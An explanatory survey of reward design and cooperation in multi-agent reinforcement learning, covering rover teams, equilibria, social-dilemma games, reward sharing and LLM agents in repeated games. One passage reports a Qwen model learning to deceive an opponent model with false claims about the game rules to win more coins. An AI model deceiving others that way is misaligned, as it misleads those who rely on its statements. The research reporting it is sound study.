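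In another test, knowing the true function was not enough to get the rovers to the most valuable sites. They started inside a ring of sites worth 5 each, with a ring of sites worth 15 further out. Every site needed three rovers, and the rovers had time to observe only about 40% of the sites. With D++, they learned to stay in the inner ring because a rover that left its group lowered the team's score. By the D++ formula, a rover alone at an outer site would earn 15/2 = 7.5, more than the 5 it earned in a group at an inner one. The rovers probably got stuck because they hardly ever reached the outer ring to earn that reward. With the Gaussian process, uncertainty about the outer ring led the rovers to explore it. They took longer to learn than with D++ but finished with a higher score. When the researchers put the valuable sites in the inner ring instead, these rovers explored the outer ring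 and then returned to the inner one.

### Bonuses for exploring together

Other researchers kept the credit rule and made it easier for rovers to meet. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer started with easier tasks and gradually increased the size of the world and the number of rovers each site needed. In terms of the earlier example, rovers that have learned to visit a site that needs only one or two of them already have a high p when the requirement rises to three. Combining this curriculum with marginal-contribution rewards improved performance by up to 56%. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) instead replaced the rare rewards in the rover task with smoother ones, and the rovers learned faster and scored higher than with the task's own rewards.

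In the most recent rover study, *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) rewarded rovers for exploring. They trained the rovers with MAPPO, the same algorithm as the wildfire crews, on a team reward that arrived only at the end of each 50-step episode. They then added one of two individual bonuses. One rewarded a rover for making observations unlike its earlier ones. The other, called CCL, also took teammates' observations into account.

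To calculate the CCL bonus, the program counts how many of the rover's stored observations resemble its current one and how many resemble its previous one. How close a match has to be depends on what the whole team is observing. Aydeniz and colleagues describe this as rewarding a rover for observations that fit with its teammates'. But the program reverses the sign before giving the bonus, so the rover gets more when its current observation is rarer than its previous one.

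In the easier version, there were two sites, each needing three, four or five rovers. Teams of six, eight and ten did moderately well with the simple novelty bonus and better with CCL. The harder version had one distant site and only as many rovers as it needed, from three to six. The team scored 1 if they all got there and 0 otherwise. With the novelty bonus, the rovers crowded into the same areas without reaching the site. With CCL, they learned to observe it. Mixing the two bonuses sped up early learning in the easier version but helped less in the harder one.

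The rovers were also learning from a team reward, so sharing the score was clearly not enough to solve the task. The comparison doesn't show whether CCL is better than D++ or marginal contribution, because Aydeniz and colleagues tested neither. The designers also gave CCL some help by multiplying a rover's bonus by a site's value when the rover came within range of the site. A rover that arrived alone could therefore earn something for finding the right place, much as it would under D++.

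### Stable states in which nobody helps

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action. The three rovers with small sites have two such equilibria. In one, all three go to the big site, the team scores 10, and no rover gains by leaving. In the other, all three stay at their small sites and the team scores 3. A rover that moves alone from there to the big site lowers its marginal contribution from 1 to 0.

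Team reward has the same equilibria as marginal contribution, because both rank an agent's actions in the same order when its teammates' actions stay fixed. The rover that moves alone lowers everyone's score from 3 to 2 under team reward, so it learns to go back. The failure therefore comes from the task and from rovers trying alternatives one at a time, as well as from the credit rule.

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (2014) points out that marginal contribution guarantees that an equilibrium exists, whatever the scoring function. Any move that raises an agent's reward raises the team's score by the same amount, and the score can't rise forever because there are a finite number of arrangements. For the same reason, the best arrangement is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria may be much worse.

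A designer can try to steer agents towards the better equilibrium. Potential-based shaping gives an agent a bonus for moving to a promising position and takes the bonus back when it leaves. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this leaves the equilibria unchanged but can change which one the agents learn. They added the bonus to each agent's marginal contribution in a problem where 100 agents had to spread over a beach, and the agents learned 23.8 times faster. However, the bonus directed agents to particular sections of the beach by number, so the designers had already done much of the coordinating.

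How bad the worst equilibrium can be depends on how agents' efforts combine. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) studies agents that choose among sites, where each site's score depends on how many agents are there. If each extra agent adds less than the one before, the worst equilibrium under marginal contribution still reaches at least half of the best possible score, a bound A. Vetta had already proved for a broader class of games. In one example, ten vehicles chose among targets, and each had an 80% chance of hitting the target it chose. The guarantee was 55.6% of the best score, and the worst result in 100,000 random cases was 71.5%. *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2022) shows that team reward also guarantees at least half of the best score when returns diminish in this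 way, even if the agents take turns and each chooses only once.

The guarantee is much weaker if each extra agent adds more than the one before. Let w(n) be the score of n agents at a site, with w(1) = 1. Paccagnan and Marden show that the best possible guarantee is then n/w(n), and that giving each agent at a site an equal share of its score achieves it. If a site's score grows with the square of the number of agents, the guarantee for ten agents is 10/100, or 10%. For marginal contribution, their formula gives 1/(2n − 1) in this case, or about 5%.

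To see why marginal contribution does worse, suppose ten rovers are all at site A, which scores 100. Nine would score 81, so each rover's marginal contribution is 19. Site B scores 19 times as much as A for the same number of rovers, but a rover that goes there alone also earns 19, so no rover gains by leaving. Under equal shares, each rover earns 10 at site A. The first rover would move to B for 19, and the others would gain even more by following. Equal shares give the better guarantee here, where extra agents make each other more productive, but they were the worst of the three rewards in the bar problem, where extra visitors made the night worse for everyone.

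A site that needs three rovers is an extreme case of this. If one rover scored 0.1 there, two scored 0.2 and three scored 10, the best possible guarantee for a team of three would be 3%. The guarantee shrinks to zero as the score for a lone rover does. These are worst cases, and a team may do far better in practice, but the theory does not guarantee this when coupling is tight.

All of this assumes that agents change their actions one at a time. In *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013) let groups switch together in games where the team's score is the sum of the agents' rewards and each agent earns at least its marginal contribution. With n agents, the worst equilibrium in such a game can be as low as 1/n of the best score, but any state that no group would want to leave together reaches at least half of it. The three-rover site falls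 outside this class, because the rovers' marginal contributions add up to 30 when the team scores only 10. Still, if the three rovers could agree to leave their small sites together, each one's marginal contribution would rise from 1 to 10, and the team reward each receives would rise from 3 to 10.

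## Agents that share a river and an orchard but are paid for their own harvest

Once the three rovers were together at the big site, none gained by leaving. The two warehouse robots that could clear aisles for each other were in a social dilemma, where either would gain by going back to carrying.

Researchers long studied such dilemmas as games with a single choice, to cooperate or defect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that helping usually takes many steps, so an agent has to learn how to help while still learning whether to. They called games with this feature sequential social dilemmas.

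### Helping as a skill

Leibo and colleagues started from a definition in which a one-choice game is a social dilemma if cooperating together pays each agent more than defecting together, cooperating alone, or taking turns to exploit each other. The agents must also be tempted to defect, either by greed, where defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it, or by fear, where defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating with it. The two robots face both temptations. Carrying gets each robot three parcels instead of two if the other clears, and one instead of none if the other carries.

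No single move in a game of 1,000 steps counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues classified whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival after two hits. Agents fired often if they had trained where apples were scarce, and less if apples had been plentiful. The researchers paired peaceful and aggressive policies in every combination and recorded the average payoffs. Gathering was a sequential social dilemma if these averages met the conditions above.

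They did the same for Wolfpack, in which two agents chase prey and earn more if both are near when one catches it. Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the standard one-choice game with both greed and fear. But agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where the hard part is hitting a moving rival, and hunted together more in Wolfpack, where the hard part is coordinating. So two games with the same payoffs can lead to opposite results, depending on whether helping or harming is harder to learn.

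### A dirty river and a thinning orchard

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two games that have since become standard tests. In both, five agents move around a grid, and each gets a reward of 1 for every apple it picks.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in an orchard some distance away. No apples grow once waste covers 40% of the river, and each episode starts just past that point. An agent can help the others by cleaning up waste, but it earns nothing for doing so. Harvest has no river, and agents help each other by leaving some apples unpicked. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability of 5% per step if at least three apples remain within two squares, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains, and never if none do.

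Under own-output reward, agents gradually stop cleaning the river. At first, they act at random and sometimes clean enough for a few apples to grow. Only apples earn reward, so the agents learn to find the orchard and stay there. Suppose a spell of cleaning then makes ten more apples grow, which the five agents share equally, while the cleaner misses four it could have picked. The group gains six apples, but the cleaner loses two, so it learns to clean less. When every agent has learned this, the orchard is bare. By then, one agent's cleaning may be too little to restart growth, in which case it earns zero whether it cleans or not and has no incentive to start cleaning again.

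Harvest starts well and then collapses. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) followed this process in a similar game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked whatever apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. As the agents got better at finding dense patches, they picked the apples faster than they could regrow. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted at random.

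A lone agent in the same game learned to harvest sustainably. Suppose that picking an apple now means three fewer apples later. A lone agent that picks it bears the whole loss and ends up two apples down, so it learns to leave the apple. When five agents share the loss equally, the one that picks the apple gains 1 and loses only 0.6. If all five do this, each ends up two apples down, just as the lone agent would. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) added agents to a version of Harvest. All five training runs kept up good harvests with two to four agents, but performance collapsed with five to seven.

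Perolat's agents eventually recovered by learning to hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, rather than by learning restraint. As they learned to use the beam, fewer agents were picking at any one time and the apples grew back. The total harvest ended slightly above its starting level. With the beam disabled, harvesting was much less sustainable.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both games and measured helping directly. In Cleanup, agents rewarded for their own harvest cleaned about 9 river tiles and collected no apples, while agents given a team reward cleaned about 110 tiles and had a return of 970. In the open version of Harvest, agents rewarded for their own harvest left about 1 apple on the map, compared with 24 for agents given a team reward.

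The zero in Cleanup may be partly because the agents never discovered cleaning. In Guo's version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so the task is tightly coupled, like the rovers' problem. Willis and colleagues started from a policy that had already learned to clean and pick apples on its own. After seven agents trained together, each rewarded for its own harvest, three still cleaned at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. These agents kept cleaning because they got to eat some of the apples it produced.

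### Disliking an unequal harvest

Hughes and colleagues tried to restore helping by adding a dislike of inequality to each agent's reward. They took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed it to explain why people share in laboratory games. With N agents and harvests r, agent i receives

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises having less than others and the β term penalises having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call them envy and guilt. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the program compares running totals in which older apples gradually fade.

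The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even this small β matters because the penalty applies at every step. If the running total fades by 4% a step, an apple that keeps an agent ahead of all four others adds a penalty of 0.05 at the first step and about 1.25 in total, which is more than the reward for the apple.

Guilt helped agents cooperate in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's harvest was large, whereas self-interested agents failed to reach a good outcome. Cleaning quickly reduces an agent's lead because it makes apples grow for the others. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt penalty, which suggests that guilt worked by giving agents an immediate signal about damage that would otherwise show up much later.

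Envy did not help in Cleanup. It acts like a ranking reward for any agent that is behind, so a cleaner that lets others get ahead is worse off than if it were rewarded only for its own harvest. In Harvest, though, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, while guilt helped only slightly. The agents could fine each other, and each fine took 1 from the reward of the agent imposing it and 50 from the target's. An envious agent had a reason to fine whoever was picking fastest, and the others learned to pick less. The fines used up a huge part of the group's reward.

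Hughes and colleagues found that guilt works only when most agents in the group have it, because agents without it can exploit the others. Guilt also affects only agents that receive more reward than others. In the original warehouse example, A receives the same reward as B if it carries and less if it clears the aisle, so guilt never applies and A still learns to stop clearing.

Guo and colleagues tested a related method, which penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own strays from a target. In Cleanup, the return was 0.02 when agents aimed to keep everything, 51 when they aimed for equality, and 1,060 when each aimed for the others to average about 2.4 times its own reward. In open Harvest, aiming for equality did no better than aiming to keep everything. These results suggest not expecting too much from fairness alone, but they don't directly test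 Hughes's formula. The penalty treats being ahead and being behind alike, and Guo and colleagues tuned its strength only for fully altruistic agents.

### The case against simply sharing the score

Team reward would have been a much simpler fix, but Hughes and colleagues gave several reasons for not using it. They wanted to explain how cooperation can emerge among individuals, and a shared reward gives those individuals a common goal from the start. They also cited free-riding, which they call the "lazy agent" problem, and noted that agents get misleading rewards from their teammates' actions, a problem that worsens in larger groups. In practice, a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy. Agents trained on a team reward also adapt to their particular teammates, so they may do badly with new ones.

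The wish to study individuals is a reason for their research programme, but it doesn't show which reward works better. The laziness argument is about performance, and Guo's figures support only a mild version of it. Compared with rewarding each agent for its own output, team reward raised the return from 0 to 970 in Cleanup and from 67 to 420 in open Harvest. But the return in Cleanup was higher still when the agents shared only part of their rewards.

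Willis and colleagues found that seven agents with a team reward collected less in total in their version of Harvest than one agent did alone. All seven would have earned more if six had stayed in an empty corner while the other harvested.

### Gifts and contracts

Some remedies leave every agent maximising its own reward but let agents give each other reward in return for help. The simplest is a gift, where one agent transfers some of its reward to another. B could give A a parcel and a half for clearing the aisle. But once the aisle is clear, B gains nothing by giving, so it learns not to, and A then has no reason to clear the aisle. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that gifts can't change a game's Nash equilibria. In the paper's experiments, agents that could give gifts did much worse than agents that could sign contracts.

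A contract fixes the payment in advance. One agent proposes it, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The program then adjusts everyone's rewards automatically, so no agent can break the deal, though each can still act as it likes. Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are those of the two-robot game minus 3. In terms of parcels, the contract makes a robot that carries pay 1.5 to the other, and the payments cancel if both carry.

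| | Other clears | Other carries |
|---|---|---|
| Robot clears, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Robot carries, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Robot clears, with contract | 2 | 1.5 |
| Robot carries, with contract | 1.5 | 1 |

With the contract, each robot does better by clearing, whatever the other robot does. Both should accept the contract, because without it they would each end up with one parcel instead of two.

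In Cleanup, the contract paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it cleaned up, and the other agents split the payment. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four others nearby had to pay the rest of the group. Learning which contract to propose was difficult in these larger games, so Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents under random contracts and then taught them to choose. Groups of two, four and eight agents nearly always did at least as well as a single program controlling all of them. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much room that there was hardly a dilemma.

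They also proved that if agents can see the whole game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome is the best one for the group. An outcome is stable if no agent would gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game. But the agent that proposes the contract can keep the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than they would be without a contract. The proof also fails if more than one agent can make proposals. Finally, someone has to know which acts to pay for. The designers knew that waste and sparse apples mattered, and wrote the contracts accordingly.

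### Keeping a quarter of the harvest

In reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of everything it earns and divides the rest equally among the other agents, so no one has to identify the helpful acts. Setting s to 1 gives own-output reward, and setting it to 1/n in a group of n agents has the same effect as team reward. Reward exchange resembles schemes that share rewards within subgroups, but it shares them across the whole group.

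Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while each still gains by cooperating. In the two-robot game it is two-thirds. If each robot keeps a share s, one that clears loses s × 1 of its own parcels and gains (1 − s) × 2 of its teammate's, so it comes out ahead when s is below 2/3. An earlier paper, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), introduced the measure for one-choice games like this and gives an example where it is three-quarters.

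Cleanup and Harvest have no such formula, so Willis and colleagues measured the level by experiment. They trained seven agents, rewarding each for its own harvest, until the agents settled into selfish behavior. They then lowered s in stages to find the largest value at which the total harvest was statistically as good as the best.

In Harvest, the level was between 29% and 33%. The total rose from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%, which made an agent's own apple count two and a half times as much as a teammate's. In Cleanup, the level was between 25% and 29%. The total rose from 3,646 when agents kept 33% to 4,613 when they kept 25%, which made an agent's own apple count twice as much as a teammate's. Full sharing would have left each agent with 14% of its own rewards. In one recording of Cleanup after the exchange, an agent cleaned full-time and picked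 no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

These levels give a rough idea of how much helping was worth. If an agent gives up k apples to clean, and cleaning produces b more that all n agents pick in equal shares, the agent gains from cleaning under exchange when s is below b/(n × k). For seven agents and a level of 0.25 to 0.29, b is about twice k, so on this simplified account each apple that a cleaner gave up produced about two for the group.

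Undoing selfish habits took more sharing than preventing them, which also made the measured levels lower than they might have been. When Willis and colleagues started instead from policies that had only played alone, agents learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own reward than the measured level, though they learned more slowly.

Guo and colleagues varied the exchange in the same way. Their figures for Cleanup and open Harvest are below.

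| Value of a teammate's apple, relative to one's own | Cleanup return | Harvest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own output) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (team reward) | 970 | 420 |

Agents did best in Cleanup when a teammate's apple counted half as much as their own, the same ratio that Willis and colleagues found. They cleaned about as many tiles at that ratio as under team reward (107 and 110), but their return was almost twice as high. Team reward therefore produced plenty of helping, but it probably lacked a clear signal for the rest of the job, such as picking apples efficiently. In Harvest, agents kept doing better as sharing increased, up to full sharing, so the two studies disagree about that game. They used different versions of it and different training procedures, and a designer would have to measure the right ratio for each new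 task.

### Language models that train on their own winnings

Large language models start out with some cooperative habits from human text and earlier training, but these habits don't always stop them from learning to defect. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2b, to maximise their own returns in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both learned to defect, for an average payoff of 1 per round.

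*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with neutral labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect", every model earned more than the greedy payoff before training and gradually fell to it during training. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and learned greedy play without cooperating first.

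One of the bargaining games, Trust-and-Split, shows how much the agents lost by not cooperating. Two agents divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other, depending on their private hands of rock, paper or scissors. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If the agent that values the coins more always takes them all, each agent averages 50 points per round, as long as the roles even out over time. If both demand everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

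Models that trained on their own payoffs ended up at 27.5. They still told each other their hands honestly, but then both asked for all the coins. Honesty doesn't lower an agent's payoff if the other agent will demand everything regardless, so the models had little reason to unlearn it. Giving up coins did lower their payoffs, and they stopped doing it. A Qwen model that trained against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to mislead it by sometimes claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this and asked for less.

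When Piche and colleagues rewarded each model with the sum of both payoffs, the average rose to 49.9, almost the maximum. But these models had learned to give way to anyone. Against models trained on their own payoffs, they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. This may never matter in a warehouse where the designer trains every robot, but it matters a great deal if the agents will meet others that belong to somebody else.

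Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, which gives an agent extra credit for actions that benefit the other agent when it has been doing well recently, and reduces the credit for those actions when it has been doing badly. The result is something like tit for tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff was 2.96, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed this adjustment. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy opponents, which got 30.0. The method requires access to the other agent's rewards during training, and two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

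Ordinary training may push models the same way even when it doesn't include such games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, cooperation fell more steeply than before as cooperating meant giving up more. *CoopEval* (2026) cites evidence that training models to reason makes them free-ride more.

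Agents can also learn to cooperate from their own payoffs alone if they train with a wide enough range of partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The models chose each move from the history of the game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent with randomly chosen habits. The agents weren't told which they were facing, so they learned to work it out and adapt within a game. When an agent adapts, its partner can put pressure on it by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. When two such agents put pressure on each other, both became more cooperative. When the researchers removed the random opponents, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents went back to defecting.

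## Game-playing teams whose rewards are partly shared

Agents in Cleanup did best when they were rewarded for a teammate's apple, but less than for their own. A few years earlier, in a far more complicated game, OpenAI had similarly based each agent's reward partly on its own results and partly on the team's. The fraction from the team is called the mixing weight, w.

### Team spirit in Dota 2

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five heroes spend about 45 minutes trying to destroy each other's base. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes, and each hero's reward was

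(1 − w) × its own reward + w × the team's average reward.

Berner and colleagues called w "team spirit". A hero's own reward included points for gold and experience and a penalty of 1 for dying. The full list of rewards also includes points that every hero earned when the team won or destroyed a building, whatever the value of w, so even at w = 0 heroes were not rewarded only for their own output. Irpan (2018), commenting on an early version before that list was published, wrote that team spirit was the only direct encouragement for teamwork.

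In the original ten-month run, w started at 0.3 and had reached 1 by late November 2018. In a second run, which repeated the training from scratch, w also started at 0.3 and began rising to 0.8 on day 13. It was then meant to rise to 1, but the second run matched the original's skill before that happened.

OpenAI always wanted heroes to act for the whole team. But Berner and colleagues started with a low w, the weight on shared rewards, because a hero rewarded for everyone's results gets a noisy signal about its own play. With a low w, it could first learn the basics of moving and fighting.

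Berner and colleagues tested different values of w in smaller runs. They measured skill with a rating on which random play scores 0, a script that beats beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Heroes with w = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125. Those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 did best at ratings of 150 and 175. The researchers expected 1 to be best later in training but did not test it. They also tried choosing w at random for each game to encourage different styles of play, but soon gave up.

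In another small run, Berner and colleagues removed all the intermediate rewards, so heroes learned only from winning or losing. These heroes learned much more slowly but still reached 155. Berner and colleagues watched the games and judged that the heroes played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights later. The detailed rewards may therefore have mattered more for basic skills than for teamwork. Nobody reported how often heroes helped each other at different values of w, so the evidence is about skill, not helping.

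### When helping pays

Suppose an agent gives up c of its own reward to bring a teammate b. The part of its reward that depends on its own results falls by (1 − w)c. The team's total rises by b − c, so the average over n agents rises by (b − c)/n, and the agent receives w times that. Helping pays when

w(b − c)/n > (1 − w)c,

or, rearranged, when w is above nc/(nc + b − c). If c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold for a team of five is 5/9, or about 0.56. It is 0.33 for a pair, 0.71 for a team of ten, 0.86 for 25 and 0.96 for 100.

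The threshold rises with n because the formula uses the team's average. If each agent received w times the team's total instead, helping would increase an agent's reward whenever w was above c/b, which is 0.2 here, regardless of team size. In both versions, helping increases an agent's reward when a teammate's point is worth more than c/b times as much to the agent as a point of its own. But using the total would also give larger teams more weight in training simply because they are larger, which is why *s³* (2026), the method for training swarms of language models, avoids adding up its agents' scores.

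The calculation also assumes that the group shares the cost of helping. If the helper bears the whole cost, as a worker does with effort, the helper gets back at most b/n. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping gives the helper no net gain in a team of five or more, even at w = 1. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) models teams whose members split the output equally but bear their own costs, and finds that each member's effort falls as the team grows.

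For a team of five, the table shows how large the gain from helping must be, as a multiple of what the helper gives up, before helping raises the helper's own reward. It also shows how much of the variation in an agent's reward comes from its teammates, assuming that all five agents' results vary independently and by the same amount.

| Mixing weight | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost | Variation due to teammates |
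|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |

OpenAI's starting value of w, 0.3, gave heroes a clean signal but very little reason to help each other. For example, a hero received about 0.4 for finishing off one of the enemy's minor units and lost 1 for dying. If a hero had to choose between gaining that 0.4 and saving a teammate's life, with nothing else at stake, saving the teammate would bring it more reward only if w was above 0.77, so at 0.3 it does better to let the teammate die.

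### Sharing within smaller groups

A designer can change how many agents each agent shares rewards with, rather than how much it shares. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) split agents into equal teams and gave each agent its team's average reward. The teams neither competed nor shared rewards with each other.

In one experiment, 30 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent met a random partner, saw which team the partner belonged to, and chose whether to give up a reward of 1 (c) to give the partner 2, 5 or 10 (b). Radke and colleagues worked out what an agent should do if it had to choose before learning the partner's team. Cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's average reward by (b − c)/2, while cooperating with an outsider lowers the agent's reward by c. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only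 if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). When b is 5, that threshold is one in three, but with five teams the chance was one in five.

When the benefit was 2, agents in five teams of six cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. When it was 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders too. With a benefit of 5 or 10, every way of dividing the agents into teams did about as well as a single group of 30, while agents on their own did badly.

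Cooperation with outsiders is hard to explain, because agents could see whom they were facing and defecting on an outsider always raised their team's reward for that round. In later work, the researchers suggested that sharing makes rewards less variable and that success with teammates strongly reinforces cooperating. The agents may also have failed to learn that defecting on outsiders earned more. In a team of six, it adds only a sixth of a point to each member's reward, which is hard to detect among five teammates' results. If that is the reason, a better learner might stop cooperating with outsiders.

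Radke and colleagues then trained six agents in Cleanup. Two teams of three and three teams of two both collected more apples than one team of six. In the single team, four agents usually cleaned and only two picked apples. With the smaller teams, two cleaned and four picked. Without teams, one agent typically cleaned while the other five relied on its work.

The single team failed because its agents helped too much. Four cleaned when two were enough, which left too few to pick the apples. The smaller teams did better overall, but the results were less fair. With three teams of two, one team usually supplied no cleaner and relied on the other two teams to clean.

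### Why middling teams learned best

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, use a simple world to show how sharing rewards can help agents learn. The world has a switch and a place to collect rewards. Visiting the switch earns nothing but makes the next reward available, and an agent must visit it again after each collection. A lone agent must learn that visiting the switch leads to a reward later. When teammates share rewards, an agent at the switch gets a share immediately if a teammate is collecting at that moment. Radke and colleagues proved that, in settings like this, a larger team makes that immediate share more likely.

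An agent in a larger team is also more likely to get a share of the reward while doing nothing useful. As the team grows, the average reward approaches a constant, and Radke and colleagues proved that the information it carries about the agents' behaviour falls to zero. Part of this loss comes from averaging, and a designer could undo that part by scaling up the reward. But scaling doesn't make it easier to separate an agent's own effect from its teammates' results.

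In a version with two extra places where nothing happened, a lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67%. Pairs also came closest to the best division of time between the places. In larger teams, too many agents went to the switch and too few collected rewards, much as too many agents cleaned in Cleanup.

Radke and colleagues found a similar pattern in two larger games. In Neural MMO, a survival game in which agents need food and water, a lone agent learned nothing useful and teams of two to four did best. In Cleanup, with a single team on the map, teams of two and four did best. In the team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river, while in the team of six, three agents cleaned but two of them covered the same part.

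The Cleanup result probably exaggerates the learning problem, because the researchers reported the average reward per agent, and a larger team on the same map shares the same orchard among more agents. The 2022 experiment is better evidence because it always had six agents. A single large group can also learn well, as the group of 30 did in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is always best for the group and the agents don't have to divide up the work.

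### Keeping a fifth for oneself

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) combined both approaches in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights, summing to 1, on its own reward, its team's average reward and the average reward of all agents. Using three teams of two in Cleanup, the researchers tried 21 combinations of weights, with eight training runs for each. The table gives the average reward per agent for four of these combinations.

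| Weight on own reward | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that put a fifth of the weight on their own rewards and the rest on everyone's did 33% better than agents that shared all rewards. Four combinations with most of the weight on the team also did at least 30% better. The best of 21 results could be high by chance, but that is less likely when several neighbouring combinations also do well.

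Under full sharing, the typical result was again four cleaners and two pickers. A cleaner received a sixth of a point for every apple, whoever picked it, so it had little incentive to pick apples itself. When agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and the rest on their team's, picking an apple earned the picker a third of a point instead of a sixth. Two of the cleaners became pickers, and the remaining two kept the river clean enough for everyone. When the weight on their own reward was 0.4, only one of the three teams reliably supplied a cleaner.

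In the best combination, an agent's own apple counted 2.5 times as much as another agent's. Willis and colleagues got their best results in Cleanup at a similar ratio. They measured the share s of its own reward that an agent keeps, which equals 1 − w + w/n, where w is the mixing weight and n is the number of agents. The range they found for seven agents corresponds to a mixing weight of about 0.83 to 0.88, close to the 0.8 used here.

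Radke and colleagues also tested credo in the prisoner's dilemma, with 25 agents in five teams. When cooperating took 1 from an agent's reward and added 5 to its partner's, agents that gave their own reward a weight of 0.2 cooperated more if most of the remaining weight went to their team's reward than if most of it went to everyone's. The threshold helps explain this, because a mixing weight of 0.8 is above the 0.56 needed in a group of five but below the 0.86 needed in a group of 25. An amount of self-interest that does no harm in a small group can therefore stop agents from helping in a large one.

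### Two policies for each agent

At any mixing weight below 1, the behaviour that earns an agent the most may not be best for the team. OpenAI dealt with this by raising the weight during training. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called IRAT, which gives each agent two policies, one that learns from individual rewards and one that learns from the team's reward.

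The individual policy plays the game and collects experience. The team policy learns from the same experience, with a correction because the individual policy chose the actions. Early in training, a penalty for disagreement keeps the team policy close to the individual one, so it picks up basic skills. As that penalty fades, a second one grows and pulls the individual policy towards the team policy. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

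Wang and colleagues designed one test so that the team and individual rewards would conflict. Three agents earned a team reward of 20 if they all reached a target at the same time. Each agent was also rewarded individually for approaching the target and penalised for collisions, but the target was so small that they couldn't all reach it without colliding. Agents that learned only from the team reward never found a useful policy. Agents that learned only from individual rewards succeeded less often as training went on, because they got better at avoiding each other. Agents trained with IRAT earned a much higher team reward than those trained with any other method.

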